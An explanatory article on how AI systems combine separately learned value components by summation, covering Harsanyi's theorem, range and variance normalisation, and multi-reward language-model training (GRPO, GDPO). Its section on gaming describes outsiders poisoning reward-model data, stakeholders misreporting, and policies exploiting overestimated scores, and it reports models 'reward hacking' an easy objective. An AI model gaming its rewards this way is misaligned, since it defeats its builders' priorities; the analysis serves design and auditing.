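# Summing separately learned value components: impossibility results, manipulation and stability

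## How a system chooses by adding up learned values

A decision system that has to serve several goals or people can learn a separate value function for each, then choose the action with the highest total value. A household robot might learn one function for finishing its task and another for limiting wear on its motors, and an assistant shared by a team might learn one for each member. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) described a simple early version of this design, and engineers now use related methods to train humanoid robots and steer language models.

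Adding up learned values is easy to program, and it is also a way of settling disagreements. When the functions represent people with different interests, the total determines whose interests prevail. Economists and voting theorists have studied rules for settling such conflicts since the mid-twentieth century. Their theorems about what these rules can guarantee, and about who can gain by giving them false information, apply to a machine that adds up learned values much as they do to a committee.

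### The summing rule

The setting is reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns from experience which actions bring reward. At each step the agent observes the state $s$ of its surroundings, takes an action $a$, and receives a numerical reward. Its policy $\pi$ gives the probability that it takes each action in each state.

Rewards that come later usually count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor, $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives in two steps counts as 8.1.

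The action value, or Q-value, is the total future reward, discounted in this way, that one expects if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows some policy afterwards. For goal or person number $i$, with rewards $r_{i,0}, r_{i,1}$ and so on, it is

$$Q_i^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_{i,0} + \gamma r_{i,1} + \gamma^2 r_{i,2} + \dots \mid s, a, \pi\,\right].$$

A value component is a learned function that scores every action for one goal or one stakeholder, a stakeholder being a person or group whose interests the component should represent. Its scores are normally estimates of action values, so they contain errors. The arbitrator is the part of the system that receives the scores of all $n$ components and picks the action. Under the summing rule it picks

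$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(s,a),$$

that is, the action at which the sum is largest. Many systems multiply each score by a weight $w_i$ before adding. The plain sum is the case in which every weight is 1.

A system could instead add up the rewards first and learn a single value function. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019) explain in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* that this is often impractical because the right trade-off may be unknown while the system is learning. For example, a patient choosing a treatment for a serious illness wants a high chance of a cure and few side effects, but can hardly say beforehand exactly how much of one they would give up for the other. If the system learns the components separately, it does not necessarily have to relearn everything when the weights change.

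Stakeholders can also differ in patience. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) considers an agent that acts for several people, gives each person their own discount factor, and defines the group's welfare as the sum of their discounted payoffs. A reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1 to someone with a factor of 0.9 but only 2.5 to someone with a factor of 0.5. The less patient person's payoff therefore adds less to the total, although both people will receive the same reward.

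### Where such systems occur

The early applications were for agents with several goals. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) lists robot control, the scheduling of eye movements, maintenance planning in the petroleum industry and interactive storytelling. Its own test case is a simulated rabbit that must find food and avoid a wolf on a grid of 25 squares. The example shows one attraction of the design, which is that each component has fewer states to learn. A single learner that tracks the rabbit, food and wolf together has 25³ = 15,625 states, while separate food and wolf components have 25² = 625 each.

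Two recent humanoid robot projects add scores from separate critics, or learned value functions, to shape the policy during training, and no arbitrator adds scores once the robot is moving. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures*, taught a robot to get up from the ground, from a seat or from against a wall. They sorted its rewards into four groups (the task itself, the style of the movement, its regularity, and staying upright afterwards) and trained a critic for each. Each critic yields an advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than the critic had predicted. The training program standardises the four advantages, weights them, adds them and uses the total to adjust a single policy. In simulation the resulting robot stood up in 94 to almost 100 per cent of trials, depending on the terrain, while a version with one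 critic for all the rewards never stood up. *TactileStep* (2026) uses a similar method for walking, with one critic for continuous rewards and another for rewards that arrive only occasionally.

An agent that serves several users raises a problem that these robots do not have, since the users may want different things and may know that they are influencing the result. Shelton's *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* (2000) describes a home entertainment system that chooses television programmes for whoever is in the room, with a dial for each resident to reward it. If one resident hands out rewards twice as large as another's, this should not give that resident twice the control. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an office assistant's task as maximising a weighted sum of its users' utilities, subject to rules on authority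 and confidentiality. Its tests of 26 language models fix the weights and utilities in advance, so they measure how well a model obeys a stated rule, such as that a chief executive's instruction overrides an engineer's. The paper leaves more general aggregation of preferences to later work.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who train a language model on several rewards generally add the rewards and train on the total. Others combine the components only while the model is writing. *Merge and Guide* (2025) says the standard method is to have several value models score the text so far and take a weighted sum of their scores. It proposes merging the value models into one, because running all of them at every step takes a lot of computation.

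The closest present-day case to the summing rule comes from Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *MAVIS*. They train a small value model for each objective, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. At every step a large language model proposes its most probable next tokens (words or pieces of words), the value models score each candidate, and the system adds the scores using weights $\lambda_m$ that the user sets. It then adjusts the language model's original probabilities, $\pi^{\text{ref}}$:

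$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi^{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\eta}\sum_{m} \lambda_m Q_m(s,a)\right).$$

The system draws the next token at random from the adjusted probabilities, so a high total makes a token likelier without guaranteeing it. The number $\eta$ sets how closely the output keeps to the original model. As $\eta$ approaches zero, the probability of choosing the candidate with the largest weighted sum approaches one, which gives the summing rule. Carleton and colleagues report that the method matched or beat models they had fine-tuned separately for each setting of the weights. Their base models date from 2023, so the size of the benefit on current models is uncertain.

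### Three stakeholders and three actions

Suppose A, B and C share a system that must take one of three actions, $x$, $y$ or $z$, and that each component has learned its stakeholder's values exactly.

| | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | **12** | **18** | **14** |

The arbitrator chooses $y$, which is B's favourite and the second choice of A and C. A MAVIS-type system would choose $y$ most often, but not always. With a weight of one third for each stakeholder, $\eta = 1$ and equal starting probabilities, it would choose $y$ about 71 per cent of the time, $z$ 19 per cent and $x$ 10 per cent.

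A social welfare function is a rule that turns the values or rankings of several parties into one overall ranking. The summing rule is a social welfare function that here ranks $y$ above $z$ above $x$, so the arbitrator chooses $y$.

Some social welfare functions use only rankings, such as A putting $x$ before $y$ and $y$ before $z$, and ignore the size of the gaps. Majority voting on pairs is one example. B and C outvote A to put $y$ before $x$, A and B outvote C to put $y$ before $z$, and $y$ wins again. (Majorities can also form a cycle, in which case this method gives no ranking.) Other social welfare functions use numbers, including the sum, the Nash rule, which multiplies the parties' values, and the egalitarian rule, which uses only the worst-off party's value. The Nash and egalitarian rules also pick $y$ here, because $x$ and $z$ each give some party a value of zero.

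All four methods agree only because of the numbers in the table. If C's component scored $z$ at 15 instead of 10, C's ranking would stay the same and majority voting would still choose $y$. But the total for $z$ would rise to 19, so the summing rule would choose $z$. A rule that uses numerical scores can respond to strength of preference, which is the reason for using one. However, summing requires a point of B's value to mean the same as a point of C's. The Nash rule doesn't require this, since doubling all of C's scores doubles every product and leaves their order unchanged, but its choice does depend on where zero is set on each party's scale.

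Many systems are trained on comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to put a number on each. A statistical model then infers scores from the comparisons. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, infer scores separately for each party and combine them by the sum, the Nash rule or the egalitarian rule. In their example, half of the people value three options at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half value them at 0, ½ and 1. Pooling everyone's comparisons shows no difference between the options, but the Nash and egalitarian rules, applied to the separate scores, both choose the second option, a compromise that everyone values at ½.

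Each option totals 1, so an arbitrator that sums the values ranks the compromise no higher than an outcome that gives half of the people nothing. Shelton found the same tie with a simulated agent that could circle either of two loops, each of which pleased a different user. An agent that maximised the summed reward gained nothing by leaving the loop it was on. Keeping the components separate preserves information about who wants what, but adding them up discards how evenly the value is spread.

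### What gaming a component can mean

A party misreports when it tries to change the choice by giving scores, rewards or training feedback that differ from its true values. A rule is strategyproof if no party can gain by misreporting. In the example, C would gain by claiming that $z$ is worth 15, since the system would then take an action worth 10 to C instead of one worth 5. Zhong and colleagues assume that nobody misreports, and acknowledge that methods such as theirs need not be strategyproof.

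Misreporting is one of three things people may mean by gaming a component, and each needs its own defence. Either a stakeholder or the programmer who writes a component may misreport. Shelton expected this of the residents with dials, because users who know they are training a system will try all kinds of reward strategies to steer it. Programmers have the same opportunity. Simpkins and Isbell point out that if one programmer writes the wolf component on a scale several times larger than another programmer chose for food, an agent that sums the two will neglect food almost entirely. They describe an honest mismatch, but a programmer who wanted that result could create the same mismatch deliberately.

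An outsider may also corrupt the data from which a component learns. The outsider has no row in the table and may want any outcome, including for the system to fail. The value models in MAVIS, for example, learn from the ratings of publicly available reward models. Anyone who planted false comparisons in the data used to train one of those reward models could shift a component even if every stakeholder was honest. A strategyproof rule doesn't prevent this, because it ensures only that parties can't gain by misreporting.

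Finally, the acting policy may exploit a component's errors even when nobody has lied. For example, a fourth action might truly be worth 3 to each stakeholder, or 9 in total, but B's component was trained on few examples of it and mistakenly scores it at 14. The estimated total is then 20, so the arbitrator chooses the worst action available. Choosing the largest sum generally favours overestimated actions, and adding more actions creates more chances for overestimates.

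Liu and colleagues use "reward hacking" for a related fault. If one objective is much easier than the others, a model in training will often optimise the easy one, whatever weights the builder has set. This can happen even when the easy reward contains no error, because the weights have failed to convey the builder's priorities. One remedy they test counts the easy reward only once the harder one has passed a threshold.

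All three kinds of gaming can show up in a log of scores as one component with a suspiciously high number. To tell them apart, an auditor has to find out where the number came from and whether its source stood to gain.

### The order of the questions

A builder or an auditor does best to take the questions below in order. For instance, there is little point in asking whether C's numbers are exaggerated before settling what they measure.

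1. What does a point of value mean in each component, and how much should each component count?
2. Does the sum predict what will really happen? A component may have learned its values as if it alone would choose every later action, when in fact the arbitrator will.
3. Which guarantees should the rule offer? Impossibility theorems exclude some combinations, so the builder may have to give one up.
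4. Who can gain by misreporting, by how much, and what would they have to know about the other components?
5. What would remove that gain, and what would it cost the other stakeholders?
6. Does the system stay stable when people do game it? Reports may settle into an equilibrium, a set of reports from which no single party gains by changing its own, or they may go on escalating. Corrupted data and exploited errors need separate tests, because they can do damage even when every party reports honestly.

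## Choosing the weights and the scale

Adding up the components' scores assumes that a sum is the right way to combine them and that a point is worth the same in each. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for using a sum. His argument doesn't settle how much a point in each component is worth, and working that out is most of a builder's job.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The argument concerns lotteries, which are prospects whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. It assumes that each party obeys the axioms of expected-utility theory. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) sets these out as four conditions. The party can compare any two lotteries. Its comparisons are transitive, so if it ranks $p$ above $q$ and $q$ above $r$, it ranks $p$ above $r$. Mixing the same chance of a third lottery into two others doesn't change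 which of the two the party prefers. And no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it decides every comparison.

A party that meets these conditions behaves as if it gave each outcome a number, called a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, and chose the lottery with the highest expected utility. If A's values of 10, 6 and 0 are such utilities, A is indifferent between getting $y$ for certain and a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of $x$ and a 40 per cent chance of $z$.

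In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), Harsanyi assumed that the group's own ranking of lotteries also obeys the axioms. He added one link between the group and its members, now known as Pareto indifference: whenever every party is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. It follows that the group's value for any lottery $p$ is a weighted sum of the parties' values plus a constant:

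$$W(p) = c + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,U_i(p).$$

In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) applies the theorem to reinforcement learning, where it fits well because an action value is already an expected quantity. He points out that the weights must be the same in every state and under every policy.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with two people and some fruit, and the idea takes only a few lines. Let each person's utility run from 0 to 1, and let $W(a,b)$ be the group's value for an outcome worth $a$ to the first person and $b$ to the second, with $W(0,0)=0$. Assume that every such combination is possible. Now compare two lotteries:

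- A fair coin decides whether the outcome is $(a,b)$ or $(0,0)$.
- A fair coin decides whether the outcome is $(a,0)$ or $(0,b)$.

In both lotteries the first person has an even chance of $a$ or nothing and the second has an even chance of $b$ or nothing. Both people are indifferent between the lotteries, so the group must be too. Because the group values a lottery at its expected value, $\tfrac12 W(a,b) = \tfrac12 W(a,0) + \tfrac12 W(0,b)$, so $W(a,b) = W(a,0) + W(0,b)$.

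It remains to find $W(a,0)$. The first person is indifferent between $a$ for certain and a probability $a$ of getting 1, and the second person gets nothing either way. The group must again be indifferent, so $W(a,0) = a\,W(1,0)$. The same reasoning for the second person gives

$$W(a,b) = a\,W(1,0) + b\,W(0,1),$$

a weighted sum whose weights are $W(1,0)$ and $W(0,1)$.

The proof does not establish how large these weights are, or even that they are positive. Pitis keeps the weak condition on purpose, because a builder may want a negative weight. If everyone except a sociopath is indifferent between two options, the group may reasonably prefer the one the sociopath likes less. A builder who wants only positive weights needs a stronger Pareto condition, under which the group prefers an option whenever at least one party prefers it and none prefers the alternative.

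The units of utility aren't fixed either. Doubling all of A's utilities doesn't change A's preferences among lotteries, and halving A's weight at the same time keeps the group's ranking the same. For the same reason, one can always rescale the parties' utilities so that every weight equals 1. A plain sum therefore isn't evidence that a system treats the parties equally, since the weights may be hidden in the units. D'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A welfarist version of Harsanyi's aggregation theorem*, describe how to obtain a symmetric formula by adding an anonymity condition, under which it makes no difference who holds which utility. That condition helps only if one can already compare the sizes of different parties' gains.

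Two further assumptions matter for learned components. The first is that all the parties use the same probabilities. If A's component was trained on data in which $z$ usually succeeds and B's on data in which it usually fails, their scores reflect different forecasts as well as different preferences, so the theorem doesn't cover their sum. The second is that the parties discount the future at the same rate. Pitis proves that if their discount factors can differ, a group that meets Harsanyi's conditions can't also stick to its plans, unless its rewards depend on what happened earlier.

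Modern systems mostly take the weights as inputs. Zhong and colleagues, for example, learn a separate reward for each party from comparisons, but they treat the list of parties and each party's weight as given. This is reasonable as long as someone does choose the weights and the components' units don't change them without anyone noticing.

### Does the theorem support utilitarianism?

Harsanyi believed he had justified utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark disagreed. They accepted that the group's value is a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, but saw no reason to think these utilities measure well-being.

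A's utility of 6 for $y$ reflects which gambles A would accept, and this can differ from how much $y$ adds to A's well-being. Suppose that $y$ adds only 1 to A's well-being, on a scale where $x$ adds 10, and that A gives it a utility of 6 because A strongly dislikes risk. Suppose also that B's and C's utilities match their well-being. The sum of utilities is still highest for $y$, at 18, but total well-being is 13 for $y$ and 14 for $z$, so a utilitarian would choose $z$.

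In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi. The objection assumes that well-being already has a definite numerical scale, which utility may not match. Sen was content to find that scale by introspection. Greaves argues that before decision theory existed, words such as "well-being" were probably too vague to pick out a single scale. People could say that one life was better for someone than another, but the ordinary meaning of the word didn't determine how many times larger one improvement was than another. Harsanyi proposed a way to make the idea exact, then asked whether utilitarianism was true in that sense. On this view, Harsanyi wasn't confused, and the dispute is about what "well-being" means.

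Mongin (1994) answers differently, by proving a version of the theorem in the framework economists use to characterise utilitarianism. He concludes that this meets at least one of Sen's main objections, but leaves several questions of interpretation open.

Greaves's defence seems sound, but it shows only that gambles are a legitimate way to set a party's scale, not that they are the only one. She accepts a separate criticism, that Harsanyi established at most weighted utilitarianism, because utilities derived separately for each person can't be compared between people.

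The dispute matters in practice because a component's scale depends on the data used to train it. A component trained on people's choices between gambles has Harsanyi's kind of scale. One trained on ratings from 1 to 10 has a scale closer to Sen's, because raters go by how large the differences feel. Adding the two components would mix scales that neither side of the debate regards as the same.

### What the sum ignores

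Harsanyi's proof treats the two coin-toss lotteries as equally good for the group. In one, the two people always do well together or badly together, while in the other, exactly one of them ends up with nothing. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself can therefore reject Pareto indifference at that step. Greaves lists this among the objections to the theorem's premises, along with doubts about whether the group's ranking must obey the expected-utility axioms.

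Humphrys (1997) raised similar concerns about machines in his doctoral thesis, *Action selection methods using reinforcement learning*. He imagined a creature whose behaviour emerges from competing agents, each with its own goal and its own learned action values. He recognised that choosing the action with the highest total value is the classic utilitarian social welfare function, and that this rule ranks 100 for one agent and 0 for nine others equally with 10 for each of the ten.

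His main complaint was about emergencies. In his example, seven agents choose between two actions:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Agents 2 to 7, each | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | **28** | **30** |

Agent 1 would lose 10 if the creature took action 2. A loss that large means the agent is facing something it can't recover from. The six other agents would each lose only 2 if the creature took action 1, but the sum still selects action 2 because their losses total 12. An agent in crisis has to outweigh all the others combined. Humphrys noted that increasing agent 1's rewards wouldn't be a good fix, because it would raise the agent's scores in every state, including states where it has little at stake.

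If the scores are accurate, the totals of 28 and 30 already include everything agent 1 stands to lose. The arbitrator has added correctly, and Humphrys rejects the trade itself. A builder whose components represent a robot's subgoals may be happy with such trades. But when the components represent people, the trade gives six of them a small convenience by letting a disaster happen to the seventh.

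Humphrys preferred to minimise the worst unhappiness. For each action, the arbitrator works out how much each agent would lose compared with its favourite action, then picks the action whose largest individual loss is smallest. This rule would choose action 1 above. In the three-stakeholder example the largest losses are 8 for $x$, 5 for $y$ and 10 for $z$, so it would choose $y$, as the sum does.

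He also gave a case in which the sum does better:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **2.98** |

Action 4 is almost ideal for three of the four agents. But every action leaves some agent with a loss of 1, so a rule based only on the largest loss ranks all the actions equally. If the creature gives in to agent 3, it takes action 3, which is disastrous for the other three. Summing the losses favors action 4 by a wide margin.

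Humphrys expected such cases to be uncommon because different agents would usually face their crises in different states. That may hold for a creature's hunger and its fear of predators, but it is less likely to hold for people who share a budget or a power supply, since one shortage can affect all of them at once. He had not tested the summing rule when he wrote, so his case against it rests on these examples.

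### Changing the scale changes the choice

Suppose the programmer of A's component multiplies every reward by ten. A's scores become 100, 60 and 0. A still prefers $x$ to $y$ to $z$ and would accept the same gambles. But the totals become 102 for $x$, 72 for $y$ and 14 for $z$, so the arbitrator switches from $y$ to $x$.

A factor smaller than ten can also change the choice. If the programmer multiplies A's scores by $k$, the totals are $10k+2$ for $x$, $6k+12$ for $y$ and 14 for $z$. The arbitrator chooses $y$ only while $k$ is between one third and 2.5. An auditor can work out a range like this for every component. A narrow range means the choice depends heavily on a number that perhaps nobody chose deliberately.

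Testing A's component alone wouldn't reveal the problem, because a learner that controls its own actions behaves in the same way whether success earns it 1 or 10. The scale begins to matter when the arbitrator adds the component to others. (Adding a constant to all of A's scores, by contrast, does no harm, since every total goes up by the same amount.)

Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021), in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by having the arbitrator learn the weights. Their arbitrator gives each component a weight between 0 and 1 based on the current state, then takes the action with the highest weighted total. It learns to set the weights from a separate global reward that measures how well the whole agent is doing. In their experiments, the method worked well when components had incompatible scales, while earlier methods got much worse.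 Because the weights can differ from state to state, a component can also gain influence in an emergency, as Humphrys wanted. However, Harsanyi's theorem no longer supports the result, because it requires fixed weights.

The method works only if there is a global reward to learn from, such as the score in a game. For a system that serves several people, the global reward would have to measure how good an outcome is for all of them together, which is what the builder was trying to decide by choosing weights.

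### Scaling by range

Without a global reward, the usual remedy is normalisation, which means rescaling each component's scores to a common range or spread before adding them. The simplest method sets each component's worst action to 0 and its best to 1:

$$\tilde Q_i(a) = \frac{Q_i(a) - \min_b Q_i(b)}{\max_b Q_i(b) - \min_b Q_i(b)}.$$

In the example A's scores run from 0 to 10, B's from 0 to 7 and C's from 2 to 10. After rescaling they become:

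| | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.571 |
| C | 0 | 0.375 | 1 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | **1.975** | **1.571** |

The arbitrator chooses $y$, and would still do so if A's programmer had multiplied all of A's values by ten. The rescaling amounts to choosing Harsanyi's weights, here one tenth for A, one seventh for B and one eighth for C.

These weights depend on which actions are on the list. Suppose we add a fourth action, $w$, which A values at −30, B at 0 and C at 2. It is the worst action for A, and B and C like it no more than $x$, which was already at the bottom of their lists. A's scores now run from −30 to 10, so A's weight falls from one tenth to one fortieth, and A's rescaled scores for $x$, $y$ and $z$ become 1, 0.9 and 0.75. The totals are then 1.00 for $x$, 2.275 for $y$, 2.321 for $z$ and 0 for $w$, so the arbitrator chooses $z$.

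Adding an action that A would hate makes A worse off, because the choice moves from an action worth 6 to A to one worth nothing. Any action that A scored below about −20.5 would have had the same effect, provided B and C scored it within their existing ranges. The unscaled sum still chooses $y$, which totals 18, while $w$ totals −28. Normalisation removes the dependence on A's units but makes the result depend on the list of actions. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, one of the conditions in Arrow's impossibility theorem, and gives some power to whoever draws up the list.

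Dhillon and Mertens made the formal case for range scaling in *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999). They prove that only one rule satisfies weakened versions of Arrow's conditions for preferences over lotteries: scale each person's utilities from 0 to 1, then add. Their replacement for independence of irrelevant alternatives requires only that the ranking stay the same when someone adds a redundant option, one that every party regards as equivalent to some lottery over the existing options. An exact copy of $y$ is redundant, but the action $w$ isn't, because no lottery over $x$, $y$ and $z$ is as bad as −30 for A. Their conditions therefore allow the switch to $z$.

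Range scaling gives every party the same maximum influence over any one choice, which is easy to explain to the people affected. It works well when a system's full list of possible actions is known and stable, but badly when the list changes from moment to moment.

### Scaling by variance

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord instead recommend giving every party's scores the same variance in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (2020). To give each party an equal say, they divide its scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores typically lie from their average. The parties can be people who disagree or moral theories to which one person gives some credence.

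Range scaling and variance scaling differ most when one party's concerns are concentrated. For example, among ten actions, one party might value nine at 0 and the tenth at 10, while a second party values five at 0 and five at 10. Range scaling puts a gap of 1 between the best and worst actions for both parties. Variance scaling gives the first party a gap of 3.3 and the second a gap of 2. Because the first party is indifferent in most comparisons, variance scaling gives it more weight in the few it cares about. Under range scaling, it would have less influence overall than the second party, even though their scores cover the same range.

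Variance scaling does not solve the problem of the added action. The table gives the totals for each method.

| Scaling | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ | $w$ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 18 | 14 | not on the list | $y$ |
| None, with A's scores multiplied by 10 | 102 | 72 | 14 | not on the list | $x$ |
| Range | 1.00 | 1.975 | 1.571 | not on the list | $y$ |
| Range, with $w$ | 1.00 | 2.275 | 2.321 | 0 | $z$ |
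| Variance | −1.25 | 1.12 | 0.13 | not on the list | $y$ |
| Variance, with $w$ | −0.91 | 2.12 | 2.25 | −3.46 | $z$ |

(For variance scaling the table also subtracts each party's average, which affects all the actions equally.)

Variance scaling is also sensitive to redundant options, while range scaling isn't. Adding an exact copy of $x$ to the original three actions reduces $y$'s lead over $z$ from 0.99 to 0.95. The effect is tiny here, but many near-copies of one action could shift the weights a good deal, so a designer who uses variance scaling has to decide what counts as one action.

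Both methods require the builder to decide which scores to include when measuring the range or spread. If the arbitrator rescales separately in each state, it discards the information that a state is unusually important to one agent. In Humphrys's emergency, range scaling within that one state turns totals of 28 and 30 into 1 and 6, because the agent in crisis counts for no more than an agent with a slight preference. If the builder measures the range over all states, and each agent's scores run from 0 to 10 overall, the totals are 2.8 and 3.0. Action 2 still wins, but the totals continue to reflect the size of agent 1's loss.

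A sensible compromise is to measure each component's range or spread once, on a fixed and documented set of states and actions, and then keep the weights unchanged so that new actions can't accidentally alter them. Someone still has to choose the reference set, but that choice is easier to inspect than one the software remakes at every step.

### Normalisation in current training

People who train language models on several rewards face the same choice. Many use the algorithm GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). For each question, the model writes a group of answers and the training program scores them. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

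The usual way to combine several rewards is to add them and then standardise the total. This doesn't correct an imbalance between the rewards, because dividing the total by its standard deviation leaves their proportions unchanged. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn written music into programs, explains that a reward with high variance can therefore dominate even when the builder gives the others substantial weight.

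Liu and colleagues found a second fault. Suppose a group has two answers, scored on two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If one answer earns nothing, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.707 whether it earned one reward or both. Their method, GDPO, standardises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results, so the better answer gets 0.707 for one reward and 1.414 for two. A final step standardises the sums over the whole training batch to keep them from growing as the builder adds rewards. GDPO is in effect variance scaling, with the sampled answers in place of the actions.

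Standardising each reward separately, as GDPO does, does not resolve every conflict. Liu and colleagues consider three answers, two of which earn only the first reward, while the third earns only the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero. GDPO preserves the difference between the answers within each reward, but with equal weights the two standardised rewards are exact opposites, so the summed advantages are again zero. Liu and colleagues nevertheless present this as a case in which GDPO preserves the difference.

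Their experiments compared the two methods on tool use, mathematics and programming. In the mathematics tests the models earned one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. These are the results on AIME, a set of hard competition problems:

| Model | Measure | Before this training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Correct | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
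| | Too long | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Correct | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Too long | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Correct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Too long | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures for all three models, though no model got as many answers right as it had before training. GDPO's advantage was less consistent on easier problems. The 7B model, for example, scored 93.9 per cent on the MATH benchmark with GDPO and 94.1 per cent with GRPO.

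The tool-use test shows why scale matters. The reward for correct format was 0 or 1, and the reward for calling the right tool ran from −3 to 3, so in the plain sum the second had six times the range of the first. Averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO produced the correct format 80.7 per cent of the time, against 76.3 with GRPO, and its average accuracy was 32.8 per cent, against 30.2. Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, and that model never learned the format.

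All these models are small by current standards, so the gains may differ in larger ones. Other groups have nevertheless adopted GDPO. *C-MORAL* (2026) uses it to design molecules, *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a model that searches for information, and *APE* (2026) uses it to improve the prompts given to image generators.

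GDPO also has the weakness of the added action, because each reward's scale depends on the other answers in the group. Suppose a model writes 16 answers, of which eight are correct but too long, seven are wrong and too long, and one is wrong but short. A correct long answer and the wrong short one each earn one reward, so they tie on the plain sum. Under GDPO with equal weights, a correct long answer gets about 0.7 and the wrong short one about 2.8, because short answers are rarer in this group than correct ones. In another group the comparison could go the other way. How much brevity counts relative to correctness therefore varies from question to question, even though the builder's weights stay the same.

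Changing a reward's weight may have little effect. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and reduced the weight on length, aiming to make the 7B model prioritize correctness. Because length was the easier reward to earn, lowering its weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share changed clearly only when the weight was lowered to 0.25.

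Changing the reward itself worked better. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, GDPO raised the 7B model's AIME score from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, above its score before training, but the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. Reducing the weight on the new length reward then steadily increased this share, as a builder would expect.

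## Learning components whose sum predicts what will happen

Even with suitable weights and scales, a sum is useful only if all the scores describe the same future. An action value includes rewards from later steps, which depend on who chooses the later actions. If each component's score assumes that its own stakeholder will get its way from the next step on, the arbitrator adds up forecasts that can't all come true, even if everyone is honest.

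Suppose that in the three-stakeholder example $x$ and $z$ pay out at once, while $y$ pays nothing itself but leads to a second choice. There the system can take $p$, which gives A 6, or $q$, which gives B 7, or $r$, which gives C 5. Each of these gives the other two stakeholders nothing. (To keep the numbers whole, ignore discounting.)

If A were in control, $p$ would follow $y$, so A's component scores $y$ at 6. By the same reasoning, B's component scores it at 7 and C's at 5. These scores match the original table, so the arbitrator chooses $y$ for its total of 18. But the arbitrator can take only one action at the second choice. It takes $q$, which gives B 7 and A and C nothing. The real total for $y$ is 7, the lowest of the three, and $z$ would have produced 14.

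### Two update rules

Components usually learn action values by trial and error. After each step, the learning program moves its old estimate part of the way towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of what comes next. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far it moves. Suppose action $a$ in state $s$ gave component $i$ a reward $r_i$ and led to state $s'$. Two common methods then update the estimate as follows:

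| Method | New value of $Q_i(s,a)$ |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | $(1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\left[r_i + \gamma \max_{b} Q_i(s',b)\right]$ |
| Sarsa | $(1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\left[r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s',a')\right]$ |

Only the last term differs. Q-learning uses the next action that is best for this component, even if the system takes a different one. The component therefore learns off-policy, meaning that it learns values for the actions it would take if it were in control. Sarsa (state, action, reward, state, action) uses $a'$, the action the system actually takes next, so the component learns values for the whole system's actions, which makes it on-policy.

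In the example, Q-learning gives $y$ scores of 6, 7 and 5. Once the arbitrator has settled on $q$ at the second choice, Sarsa gives $y$ scores of 0, 7 and 0. These total 7, so the arbitrator chooses $z$.

The Sarsa scores add up correctly because they all describe the same policy. If every component uses the same discount factor and evaluates the same policy $\pi$, the sum of their values is the value of their summed rewards under $\pi$. Q-learning breaks this link because

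$$\sum_i \max_b Q_i(s',b) \;\ge\; \max_b \sum_i Q_i(s',b).$$

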